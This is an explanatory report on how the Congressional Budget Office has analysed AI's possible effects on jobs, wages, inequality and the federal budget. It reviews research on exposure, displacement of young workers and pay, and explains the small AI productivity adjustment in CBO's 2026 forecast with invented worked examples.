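# The Congressional Budget Office on AI, Jobs, Wages and Inequality

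## What the Congressional Budget Office does and why it studied AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the nonpartisan agency that gives the US Congress budget figures and economic forecasts. On December 20, 2024, it published its first report on artificial intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget*. The report covers how AI could change growth, employment, wages and the distribution of income, and how those changes could affect federal taxes and spending. In February 2026, the agency quantified one of the possible effects by including a small productivity gain from AI in its ten-year forecast.

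### An agency that estimates but does not advise

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to give itself an alternative to the figures of the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president. CBO has a staff of about 270, mostly economists and policy analysts with advanced degrees, according to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the director, and the law requires them to choose without regard to party. CBO works for every committee of Congress, but its chief duty is to the House and Senate Budget Committees.

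Much of that work consists of cost estimates, about a thousand a year, which tell Congress how a bill would affect federal spending or revenue over the next five or ten years. (For changes to the tax code, CBO must use figures from a separate body, the Joint Committee on Taxation.) CBO also writes dozens of longer reports, most of them at the request of a committee's chair or senior minority member. None of these contains recommendations because, CBO says, policy choices involve value judgments that the agency "does not and should not make". So CBO can tell Congress that AI may move income from workers to the owners of capital, but Congress must decide whether that would be bad and whether a new tax should undo it. Think tanks can make recommendations. Equitable Growth's research review, *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026), combines a forecast with advice when it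 warns that workers might not share in AI's gains "without deliberate policy interventions".

CBO measures a bill against its baseline. As the agency explains in *CBO Explains How It Develops the Budget Baseline*, the baseline projects revenues, spending and deficits for the current fiscal year and the ten years after it, assuming that current laws generally stay in place. If the baseline has the government spending $40 billion on unemployment insurance in some future year, and a bill would raise that to $46 billion, CBO reports a cost of $6 billion for that year.

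The baseline assumes that current law stays the same, so it does not predict what Congress will do. If AI put large numbers of people out of work, Congress might well respond with a new benefit or a new tax, but the baseline would show only spending and revenue under existing law. The economic part is closer to an ordinary forecast, because CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. CBO uses that economic forecast to project every major source of revenue and every spending account, and it requires its cost estimates and reports to agree with the result. An assumption about AI in the economic forecast therefore affects estimates for bills that have nothing to do with AI.

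### How the House Budget Committee came to ask

The House Budget Committee, which commissioned the 2024 report, had already held a hearing on AI in September 2020, when Democrats held the majority. Witnesses discussed AI's likely effects on the economy, labor markets and income inequality, and what these meant for the budget (House Budget Committee Democrats, *With Smart Federal Policies and Investments, Artificial Intelligence Can Transform Our Economy*, 2020).

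By 2024 Republicans ran the committee and the emphasis had moved to saving money. On June 27 members held a roundtable with Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and Jason Payne, chief technology officer of Microsoft Federal. According to the House Budget Committee (2024), Chairman Jodey Arrington spoke of using AI to cut waste, rein in the bureaucracy and revive growth. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the AI Task Force, cited a deficit of more than $1.9 trillion and hoped AI would help find wasteful spending. Workers came up mainly in the committee's one-page brief for the event, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which stated that AI was "already augmenting the workforce". The brief also listed a potential deficit reduction of $4.5 trillion over ten years, without showing how the figure was calculated. CBO's report, published six months later,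 included no comparable estimate.

When the report came out in December, the House Budget Committee (2024) announced it as CBO's first on AI and called it a "qualitative" analysis of effects both negative and positive. The committee cited the report again a month later in *President Trump Launches Government Modernization Effort Through DOGE* (2025), just after President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. This time it explained that it had commissioned the report to give Congress a better understanding of AI's benefits. It reprinted the quotations from its December announcement but cut the words "spurring federal programs to spend more to take advantage of the technology" from the end of CBO's sentence about how AI could improve the government's goods and services.

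The cut is small, but it removed the plainest statement in the selection that AI could increase government spending. Readers who know the report only through the January release would probably not guess that CBO left the direction of the budget effects open.

### A review of research, with no estimate of its own

CBO describes the report as an overview of the "channels", or chains of cause and effect, through which AI could affect the economy and the budget. In one, a business adopts AI, each worker produces more, incomes rise, and the Treasury collects more tax. In another, the business needs fewer workers, some of them lose their pay, and the Treasury collects less payroll tax while benefit programs pay out more. CBO relied on published research to assess the links in these chains, as it generally does in its reports. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *CBO Report* (2024) notes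 that the agency cited work by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two economists known for their studies of technology and labor.

CBO did not combine the effects of these channels into a total. The report contains no CBO estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate or create, how much wages will change, or how much revenue the government will gain or lose.

A review like CBO's can be only as current as the studies it covers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes findings based on current data as "necessarily weak signals about the future" and notes that researchers have studied employers' demand for labor much more than other ways AI could affect work. The evidence available to CBO in late 2024 came from even older AI systems, and the systems have changed a great deal since. The channels CBO listed are probably less outdated. For instance, the government taxes wages and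 profits differently regardless of which AI model a company uses. But the list doesn't establish which channels will have the strongest effects.

CBO therefore concluded that the direction, size and timing of the budget effects are uncertain. The uncertainty about direction is the most far-reaching, because it means CBO would not say whether AI will raise or lower federal revenues or spending. But in a passage that the committee quoted, CBO wrote that AI could transform society as the steam engine and electrification once did.

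Eighteen months later, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) still called the nature, timing and magnitude of the changes "highly uncertain". It works through four scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Elmendorf is a former director of CBO, so the paper is not a fully independent second opinion, but it does suggest that the agency's caution in 2024 was more than institutional habit.

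### One support office and what AI could do to it

Much of the disagreement about AI and work comes from conflating different things, which an example can help separate. An office has 100 customer-support agents (all the numbers here are invented). Each agent resolves 20 requests a day, so over 250 working days the office resolves 500,000 requests a year. It charges its client companies $16 per request, for $8 million in revenue. Wages and benefits are $50,000 per agent, or $5 million in total. Ignoring rent and other costs, the owners receive the remaining $3 million. Then the office adopts an AI assistant.

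*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. If a customer service agent's job consists of ten tasks, and AI can do or help with six of them, such as looking up an order, drafting a reply or writing up the call, the job is 60 percent exposed. Exposure doesn't measure whether the agent will keep the job. Economists at the White House Council of Economic Advisers tried to go further by dividing exposed occupations according to how demanding their AI-related tasks are. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the council assumes that AI will be a tool for workers where those demands are high and may replace them in whole or large part where they are low. An agent who untangles disputed insurance claims and one who resets passwords could therefore be equally exposed but fall into opposite groups. The council based this division on an assumption about what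 is costly to automate, rather than on observed layoffs.

*Displacement* means that AI does tasks that workers used to do, so fewer workers are needed for them. In the office, for example, the assistant resets passwords by itself, so those requests never reach an agent. *Augmentation* means that AI makes workers more productive at tasks they still do, which economists call complementing them. For example, the assistant drafts a reply, and the agent checks and sends it. Both can happen in the same office at the same time.

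The *labor share* is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital. The same measure for this office starts at $5 million out of $8 million, or 62.5 percent.

Now suppose the assistant only augments. It never answers a customer alone, but with its help each agent settles 25 requests a day instead of 20. What happens next depends on how many requests come in and on who gets the extra money:

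| What happens | Agents | Pay per agent | Total pay | Left for owners | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 100 | $50,000 | $5.0 million | $3.0 million | 62.5% |
| Same number of requests, smaller staff | 80 | $50,000 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | 50% |
| 25% more requests, owners keep the gain | 100 | $50,000 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | 50% |
| 25% more requests, agents share the gain | 100 | $62,500 | $6.25 million | $3.75 million | 62.5% |
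| Price down 20%, 50% more requests | 120 | $50,000 | $6.0 million | $3.6 million | 62.5% |

The arithmetic behind the staffing column is simply

agents needed = requests ÷ requests per agent.

The assistant raises the bottom of that fraction by 25 percent. If the number of requests stays the same, 20 agents lose their jobs, even though the AI has not taken over anyone's work outright. Augmentation therefore does not guarantee employment. Requests must grow by 25 percent for the office to keep all its agents, and by more for it to hire.

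One reason requests might grow is that the price could fall. The office now needs a fifth less labor per request, so it could charge a fifth less, $12.80 instead of $16. If clients then buy exactly 25 percent more support, they spend the same $8 million as before and employment does not change. Employment rises only if the lower price leads clients to spend more on support in total, which economists call elastic demand. It is debatable whether demand for customer support is elastic. A lower price is unlikely to cause more problems with orders, though a company might start to offer support at night or in more languages.

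The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does policy research for Congress, cites a study in which firms that adopted early forms of AI between 2010 and 2023 grew faster than others in their industries. This is encouraging for agents at those firms, but it is weaker evidence about agents in general, because a growing firm may be taking customers from a rival that then lays off staff, and because firms that are already doing well may be the ones that can afford new technology.

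The number of jobs that survive does not determine who keeps the gain. The labor share falls to 50 percent both when the office dismisses 20 agents and when it dismisses nobody and the owners keep the extra revenue. Competition would lead support offices to pass the gain on to clients, and a shortage of good agents would lead them to put some of it into pay. The company that sells the assistant will also want a share. The effects may differ among agents too. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) treats as a central issue whether AI makes workers' expertise more valuable or erodes its value by offering a cheaper machine substitute. If the assistant gives a new hire the answers that a colleague took ten years to learn, the new hire gains and the colleague's experience becomes less valuable to the employer, even though headcount is unchanged.

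Speed also matters. If five agents leave every year anyway, the office can go from 100 to 80 in four years without laying anyone off. Dynan and colleagues make the same point about the whole economy. When demand for a skill declines gradually, some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields, but a sharp drop leads to layoffs.

Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios apply the office's possible futures to the national economy. Each scenario assumes faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output that growth in labor and capital does not account for, on top of the 0.1 percentage point a year that CBO already assumes from AI over the coming decade. In the first, TFP grows half a percentage point a year faster and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the second, TFP grows just as fast, but all the extra income goes to the top fifth of the distribution. The third has the same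 growth and the same unequal split, with 2 percent fewer people working. In the fourth and harshest, TFP grows a full point faster, employment is 6 percent lower and the whole gain goes to owners of capital in the top fifth. Because the first three have the same productivity growth, a forecaster who knew that rate exactly still could not tell which of them was coming. The paper leaves aside the case in which AI helps lower-paid workers most and narrows inequality, and the case in which it changes little.

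The federal budget depends on how the gains from AI are divided as well as how large they are. In *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Gaudette and Moller (2026) draw on the CBO report to describe two possibilities. AI could shift income from pay toward capital, which the government taxes differently, or it could make workers more productive, create new tasks, and raise wages and tax receipts. If the agents in the support office share the gain, they pay more income and payroll tax. If the office cuts 20 jobs instead, payroll tax receipts fall, the owners owe tax on a larger profit, and some former agents claim unemployment insurance.

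## Studies of AI's effects on jobs, occupations and pay

In 2024, CBO left open whether AI would raise or lower employment. According to Werner's (2024) summary, *AI Adoption May Reshape U.S. Economy and Federal Budget, CBO Report Finds*, AI could make some workers more productive and displace others, and it could add to wage inequality if it took over high-skill tasks in certain industries. Only about 5 percent of US businesses made significant use of AI at the time, so CBO had few effects to observe.

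In a passage that the House Budget Committee quoted, CBO wrote that generative AI, which produces text, code or images, can to some degree be "a complement to low-skilled workers within a given occupation". Research on earlier forms of AI had instead found higher wages for some skilled workers. CBO's claim compares workers in the same occupation, so "low-skilled" could describe a lawyer who is less capable than other lawyers. The claim does not imply that generative AI would raise pay in low-paid occupations.

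### What an AI assistant did for support agents

CBO saw generative AI already helping less experienced workers in fields including customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents working for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. The company gave them a chat assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. The assistant monitored each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced it in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

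With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, and agents with two months on the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. (In a 2023 draft, these figures were 14 and 34 percent.) The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

The researchers think the assistant picked up the habits of the best agents and spread them to the rest. Weaker agents did begin to write more like strong ones. When software outages cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had evidently learned something. The top agents followed the suggestions more and more, even though their work got slightly worse. Their growing reliance on the suggestions leaves later versions of the assistant with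 fewer original answers to learn from. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI disrupted the work of top performers.

These findings closely fit CBO's sentence about low-skilled workers. But the study doesn't show that AI reduces inequality, even among these agents, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured output and could not observe wages, total demand for labor or whom the company hired. They point out that a company whose novices become more productive might hire more of them or look for a system to replace them.

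Suppose pay did follow output. Most of the inequality in an economy could still lie elsewhere. The variance of pay, a common measure of its spread, splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within occupations + variance between occupations' average pay

In an invented example, two support agents earn $40,000 and $60,000, and two software engineers earn $140,000 and $160,000. With salaries measured in thousands of dollars, the variance is 100 within each occupation and 2,500 between them, for a total of 2,600. If an AI assistant changes the agents' pay to $49,000 and $51,000, the gap between them shrinks by 90 percent, but the total variance falls only to about 2,550. If each engineer then gets a $1,500 raise, or roughly 1 percent, the total rises to about 2,626, which is higher than at the start. The example deliberately uses two occupations with very different pay.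 Narrowing the gaps within occupations would matter more if their pay overlapped more.

White House economists raised a similar concern at the national level in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI*. They wrote that AI could worsen overall income inequality if it replaces workers in lower-wage jobs and complements those in higher-wage ones, but they urged caution about that interpretation.

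### How researchers score exposure, and why the scores disagree

A study of one company can't cover a whole economy, so researchers compare all occupations using exposure scores. Many later studies use the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). These are based on O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

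Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, start from the same ratings and add data on AI use. They work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and they count a task only if people use Claude for it at work often enough. Their measure, which they call observed exposure, gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that only assists a worker.

The customer service agent in the earlier example had ten tasks, and AI could do or help with six of them. If all ten take the same time, the job could score as follows:

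| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Simple count | Eloundou and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone is enough, and companies already automate the task | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model alone is enough, and agents use it as an aid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model needs extra software, and nobody uses it yet | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| AI is little help | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure of the job | 10 | 60% | 45% | 25% |

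For computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score is 94 percent, but Anthropic found enough use of Claude to cover only 33 percent of tasks. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the output can hold back use. Authorizing drug refills, for example, counts as fully exposed in theory, but the researchers had not seen Claude do it. The measure of actual use also leaves out people who use another company's AI.

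Estimates of exposure depend just as much on which technologies are counted. In a study by Eloundou and colleagues, human raters who considered language models alone put 3 percent of US workers in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed. The figure rose to as much as 49 percent when the study also counted other generative models and software that companies might build. Scores for older technologies measure something different, and jobs that score high for robots or routine manual work tend to score lower for language models.

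The newer scores broadly agree that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed to AI, but how much more depends on the comparison. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers with higher wages* reports only a slight positive correlation between exposure and earnings. Anthropic found that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than the 30 percent with no observed exposure, but that comparison leaves out everyone in between, and the unexposed group includes cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers, who aren't highly paid, also rank near the top for exposure, along with computer programmers.

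Exposure to a technology can be good or bad for a worker. Bank tellers were exposed to cash machines in the 1970s and 1980s. Yet banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent less time handing out cash and more time explaining services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets*. Teller employment fell later, as banking moved online.

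### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most striking evidence of lost jobs since CBO's report comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They used Eloundou and colleagues' scores to sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, then compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

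Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 89/110). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. With data to July 2025, the same calculation gave a shortfall of 15 percent for young workers. Earlier versions of the paper led with figures of 13 and 16 percent, but those came from a different method and aren't comparable with these.

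Employers reduced hiring, while young workers left exposed jobs less often, whether voluntarily or not. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people use it mainly as an aid. One would expect this pattern if AI displaces workers when it automates their tasks and augments them when it helps with their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the shortfall. Iscenko and Curto Millet question the AI explanation in a paper published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026). One rival explanation is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the result. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth still falls about 18 percentage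 points behind the least exposed. But the researchers had to use a sensitivity measure from before 2020 that mostly reflects goods industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, shrinking the 18 points to 9. In a second sample the estimate is 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates, or the adjustment may hide part of AI's own effect, since language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. These data can't separate the two explanations.

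Some decline was also to be expected, because exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic. They have lost roughly 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only returned them to their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

The strongest challenge to the study comes from national data, which show a much smaller gap. In ADP's records, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind that in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the gap was 2 points and could easily be zero. Changes in how the bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the discrepancy. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms outside the sample. The 19 percent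 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

A Brookings review calls claims about harm to particular groups premature. That still seems fair for the economy as a whole, but it is harder to defend for professional, information and financial services. The ADP and Census figures for those industries agree closely, and both show young workers in the most exposed occupations falling more than 20 points behind.

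### Why unemployment has hardly moved

Broader studies find much less change. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes work with the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, on how the mix of occupations shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers add up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment and halve the total, which gives the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. They compare the result with earlier periods, including the spread of computers and the internet.

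The Yale Budget Lab found a mostly stable labor market. The mix of jobs was changing a little faster than in the past, but the researchers noted that this "predates the widespread introduction of AI", as quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). Their June 2026 update again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Macroeconomic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from business surveys that AI is not replacing workers on average, although businesses expect its effect on employment to grow.

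The Yale and ADP results are compatible, because the shortfall the ADP study found would barely show up in Yale's measure of the mix of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among young workers in those occupations equals about 1 percent of all workers at most (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). If companies hired older people into the same occupations instead, the mix would not change at all.

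Anthropic studied unemployment using the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Its researchers compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30 percent with none, using data going back to 2016. After ChatGPT's release, unemployment rose slightly among the exposed workers relative to the others, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The test could detect a relative increase of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a doubling from 3 to 6 percent but not a rise of a few tenths of a point.

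The researchers did find weaker hiring of young workers in the same survey. The share of 22- to 25-year-olds who started a job in a highly exposed occupation each month fell by about half a percentage point, while the share who started one in an unexposed occupation held steady at about 2 percent. They estimate that the rate of entry into exposed occupations has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release, a drop that is barely statistically significant. They found no such drop among workers over 25. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, but the CPS data are public, so others can check the hiring figures.

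Hiring can weaken without a visible rise in unemployment because the government counts people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. If the support office shrinks only by not replacing agents who leave, the graduate it would have hired might keep her café job, take a warehouse job or go back to school, and she would not be unemployed in any of these cases. If she looks for work and finds none, she adds to the national unemployment rate. But the CPS classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation, and she has never been a support agent, so she isn't counted among unemployed support agents.

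In ADP's records, employment growth in occupations less exposed to AI made up for most of the loss in the exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell only 1.9 percent. Many of the people who did not get a job in an exposed occupation may have found a different and possibly worse job.

### Conflicting findings on pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay growth between workers more and less exposed to AI, whether young or old. But their data covered only base pay, not bonuses, commissions or company shares, which matter most in some of the well-paid occupations that are most exposed.

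*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by economists at the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the reverse. It compares occupations above and below a cutoff for actual AI use, as measured in Anthropic's data. According to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026), real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points lower in the exposed occupations, and the economists found no significant effect on employment. Low earners lost more than high earners. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that generative AI will mainly help less skilled workers, though low earners are not necessarily less skilled than others in their occupation. The exposed group contains only 11 occupations, so an unrelated slump in a few large ones could distort the result.

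Neither study measures the labor share. Comparing some workers with others can't show a shift of income from pay to capital, because the owners of capital aren't in either group. Pay can also rise while the labor share falls. If the support office's 100 agents handled 25 percent more requests at the same price per request and got a 10 percent raise, their pay would rise to $5.5 million and revenue to $10 million, so the labor share would fall from 62.5 to 55 percent.

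### What federal data cannot yet show

Federal statistics can't resolve these disagreements yet. Beech (2026) explains in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that data on unemployment, wages and job openings come from separate sources that are often late and hard to link. Federal surveys often ask businesses only whether they use AI, and the answers aren't linked to what happened to the firms' workers. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot may therefore give the same answer as a firm that has automated its whole support desk.

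The CPS comes out monthly, but its samples are too small to track young people in particular occupations very precisely. The American Community Survey is larger, but the data available for the ADP comparison ended in 2024, before much of the decline that ADP's records show. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. To connect a change in hiring to AI, researchers would also need to know which employers had adopted it and when. They can't learn this from ADP's records, because the company hides its clients' names.

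## AI in CBO's economic forecast

CBO bases its economic forecast on how much it projects the whole economy can produce, not on studies of who lost or found a job. In the February 2026 baseline, AI makes a small addition to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), 0.1 percentage point a year, which leaves output about 1 percent higher in 2036. Those figures were still current on September 24, when the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a release from the committee's senior Democrat, used the February baseline as CBO's most recent. At the end of March, CBO had 28 analytical products in progress, none of them about AI (CBO 2026).

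### How CBO projects what the economy can produce

The forecast starts from potential output, the most that the economy can produce sustainably. Aaron Betz, an economist at the agency, describes the method in a slide deck (Betz (2025), in *CBO’s Economic Forecast*). CBO estimates potential output mainly from the potential labor force, the services that flow from the stock of capital (buildings, machines, software), and TFP in the nonfarm business sector. It combines them in a version of the growth model named after the economist Robert Solow. A simple form of that model is

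output growth = TFP growth + (⅓ × capital growth) + (⅔ × labor growth)

The weights approximate the shares of income that go to capital and labor. In a hypothetical year when capital grows 3 percent, labor 0.6 percent and TFP 1 percent, output grows 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 percent. A separate model projects actual output, which can run above or below potential for a while.

AI can raise two terms in this formula, capital and TFP. A new data center adds to capital, the second term. TFP rises only if businesses get more output from the labor and capital they already have, for example when support agents resolve more requests in the same hours. The 0.1 point covers only the gain in TFP.

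To project TFP growth, CBO takes a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years. An average over that many years changes slowly. If every year counted equally and TFP growth jumped by a full percentage point in one year, the average would rise by only 0.04 point. CBO therefore estimates the effects of unusual changes separately and adds them to the average.

Betz gives several examples of what affects TFP. The surge in immigration before 2025 brought in younger workers with less education, which lowered projected TFP growth for a few years. It also brought in scientists and engineers, whose innovations raise TFP slowly. The House version of the 2025 tax and spending bill would have raised TFP through incentives for research and lowered it by reducing the number of immigrants in technical fields. CBO also estimated that an extra $500 billion of federal infrastructure spending, paid for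 by cutting other spending, would raise GDP by 0.12 percent in 2034, so a 1 percent gain from AI seems less modest by comparison.

Broadband, smartphones and earlier kinds of AI also spread over the past 25 years, so the average already includes the effects of steady technological progress. The AI adjustment is probably best read as the part of AI's effect beyond that progress.

### From a tenth of a point to 1 percent of output

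CBO's 0.1-point boost runs from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026). Bove (2026) reports the gain in output by 2036 in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out*. Rough arithmetic connects the two figures.

Ten years of gains at 0.1 percent a year compound to 1.0 percent (1.001¹⁰ ≈ 1.010). But the nonfarm business sector is only about 75 percent of the economy. The rest is mostly government, nonprofits, housing and farms. So the direct effect on GDP is

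1.0% × 0.75 = 0.75%

The remaining quarter of a percent can come from investment. When businesses become more productive, new equipment earns more, so they buy more of it. If their capital stock ends up 1 percent larger than it would have been, the growth formula adds a third of a percent to their output:

(1.0% + ⅓ × 1.0%) × 0.75 = 1.0%

This is a reconstruction with round numbers, and CBO's own calculation is more detailed. Given enough time, capital would grow in proportion to output and the gain would be about 1.1 percent. The starting figure of 0.1 is also rounded and could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, which is a wide range for an effect that accumulates over a decade.

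The AI gain of one percent of GDP would be worth about $470 billion in 2036. CBO projects federal debt of $56.2 trillion that year, equal to 120.2 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of nearly $47 trillion.

CBO's AI adjustment adds little to its growth forecast. CBO expects real GDP to grow by about 1.8 percent a year after 2026, while the Trump administration expects 3.0 percent, as AEI notes. That 1.2-point gap is twelve times the AI adjustment. The journalists Lawder and Cowan described CBO's AI boost as "nominal", meaning slight.

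The forecast also includes a loss of similar size. CBO cut its projection of the working-age population in 2035 by 2.4 million people, Bove reports, partly because of the administration's immigration policy. The US labor force is roughly 170 million, so if all the missing people would have worked, the country would have 1.4 percent less labor. Labor has a weight of two thirds in the formula, which means output would be about 0.9 percent lower. That is an upper estimate, but it helps explain why CBO called AI an "offsetting factor". CBO (2026) kept its growth projections for the years after 2026 close to those of January 2025, with some forces raising growth and others lowering it.

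CBO forecasts that productivity growth will slow despite AI. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP growth will fall from 2.1 percent a year in 2026 to 2030 to 1.8 percent a year in 2031 to 2036, because output per potential worker will grow more slowly. One would expect AI to be most widespread in those later years.

### Unemployment, wages and profits in the same forecast

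The February projections in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) include the main quantities that large-scale displacement would be likely to change:

| Year | Unemployment rate | Wages and salaries, share of GDP | Domestic corporate profits, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.3% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| 2026 | 4.6% | 42.0% | 11.1% |
| 2027 | 4.5% | 42.0% | 10.8% |
| 2028 | 4.5% | 42.1% | 10.4% |
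| 2029–2030 | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.0% |
| 2031–2036 | 4.2% | 42.1% | 10.0% |

CBO's forecast does not show a large shift of income from wages to profits. Wages and salaries fall by 0.2 percentage points as a share of GDP by 2026, then edge up. Profits fall by 1.3 points, whereas one would expect them to rise if AI were enriching companies at their workers' expense.

This table can't show whether CBO expects workers to get their full share of AI's gains, because the gains are too small. Even if AI made GDP 1 percent larger and workers received none of the increase, wages and salaries would only fall from 42.3 percent of GDP to 41.9 percent (42.3 ÷ 1.01). Other influences on wages could easily hide a drop of 0.4 percentage points.

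The wage figure also leaves out two parts of the labor share: employer-paid benefits, such as health insurance and pension contributions, and the portion of self-employed people's income that pays for their work. If $10,000 of each support agent's $50,000 were benefits, wages would be 50 percent of the office's revenue, while the labor share would be 62.5 percent. If insurance premiums then rose and the agents' wages fell by the same amount, the wage figure would drop but the labor share would stay the same.

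Corporate profits are also only a partial measure of what goes to capital. A company that borrows to buy chips for a data center pays interest to its lenders and deducts depreciation on the chips each year. Interest and depreciation reduce its profit but don't go to workers. Profits could therefore fall as a share of GDP during an AI investment boom even if the labor share also fell.

CBO projects an unemployment rate of 4.2 percent from 2032 on. That is its estimate of the noncyclical rate, the unemployment that remains when the economy is neither overheated nor in a slump, because some people are always between jobs. A forecaster who expected AI to put many people out of work permanently would have to raise that estimate or assume that more people would stop looking for work. CBO does project that the share of people aged 16 or older who work or look for work will fall from 62.5 percent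 in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, but it attributes the decline to the changing makeup of the population.

None of this rules out displacement. For example, the shortfall of young workers in ADP's payroll records could last for years without noticeably changing any number in the table.

Job growth will also be hard to interpret. CBO expects employers to add an average of 105,000 jobs a month in 2026 and only 31,000 in 2027, with almost no change in unemployment, because the labor force will grow so slowly. People might well blame AI for this slowdown, which CBO expects mainly because of aging and lower immigration.

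So far unemployment has been lower than CBO projected. Economists expected the rate to hold at 4.1 percent in September, according to International Business Times' *U.S. Job Growth Is Expected To Slow In September* (2026). CBO projected an average of 4.6 percent for the year, with about a two-thirds chance that the rate would fall between 3.9 and 5.4 percent, so 4.1 percent is within the range it considered likely. The rate shows no sign of mass displacement, though slow labor force growth may also be holding it down.

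### Whether the AI gain should be larger

Douglas Elmendorf, the former CBO director who co-wrote the four scenarios described earlier, thinks CBO should have assumed a larger gain from AI. He adds that nobody can know the right number.

Economists often estimate the total gain in TFP from a technology by multiplying the share of the economy's costs that it affects by the average saving on those costs, which gives a rough figure. If AI affects 5 percent of business costs over ten years and cuts them by a fifth, TFP rises by 1 percent, or 0.1 percent a year, the same as CBO's figure. If it affects 20 percent of costs and cuts them by a quarter, TFP rises by 5 percent, or 0.5 percent a year. Neither pair of assumptions is absurd. To choose between them, a forecaster has to guess what AI systems will be able to do in the 2030s, how many businesses will use them, and how much those businesses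 will spend on checking the results.

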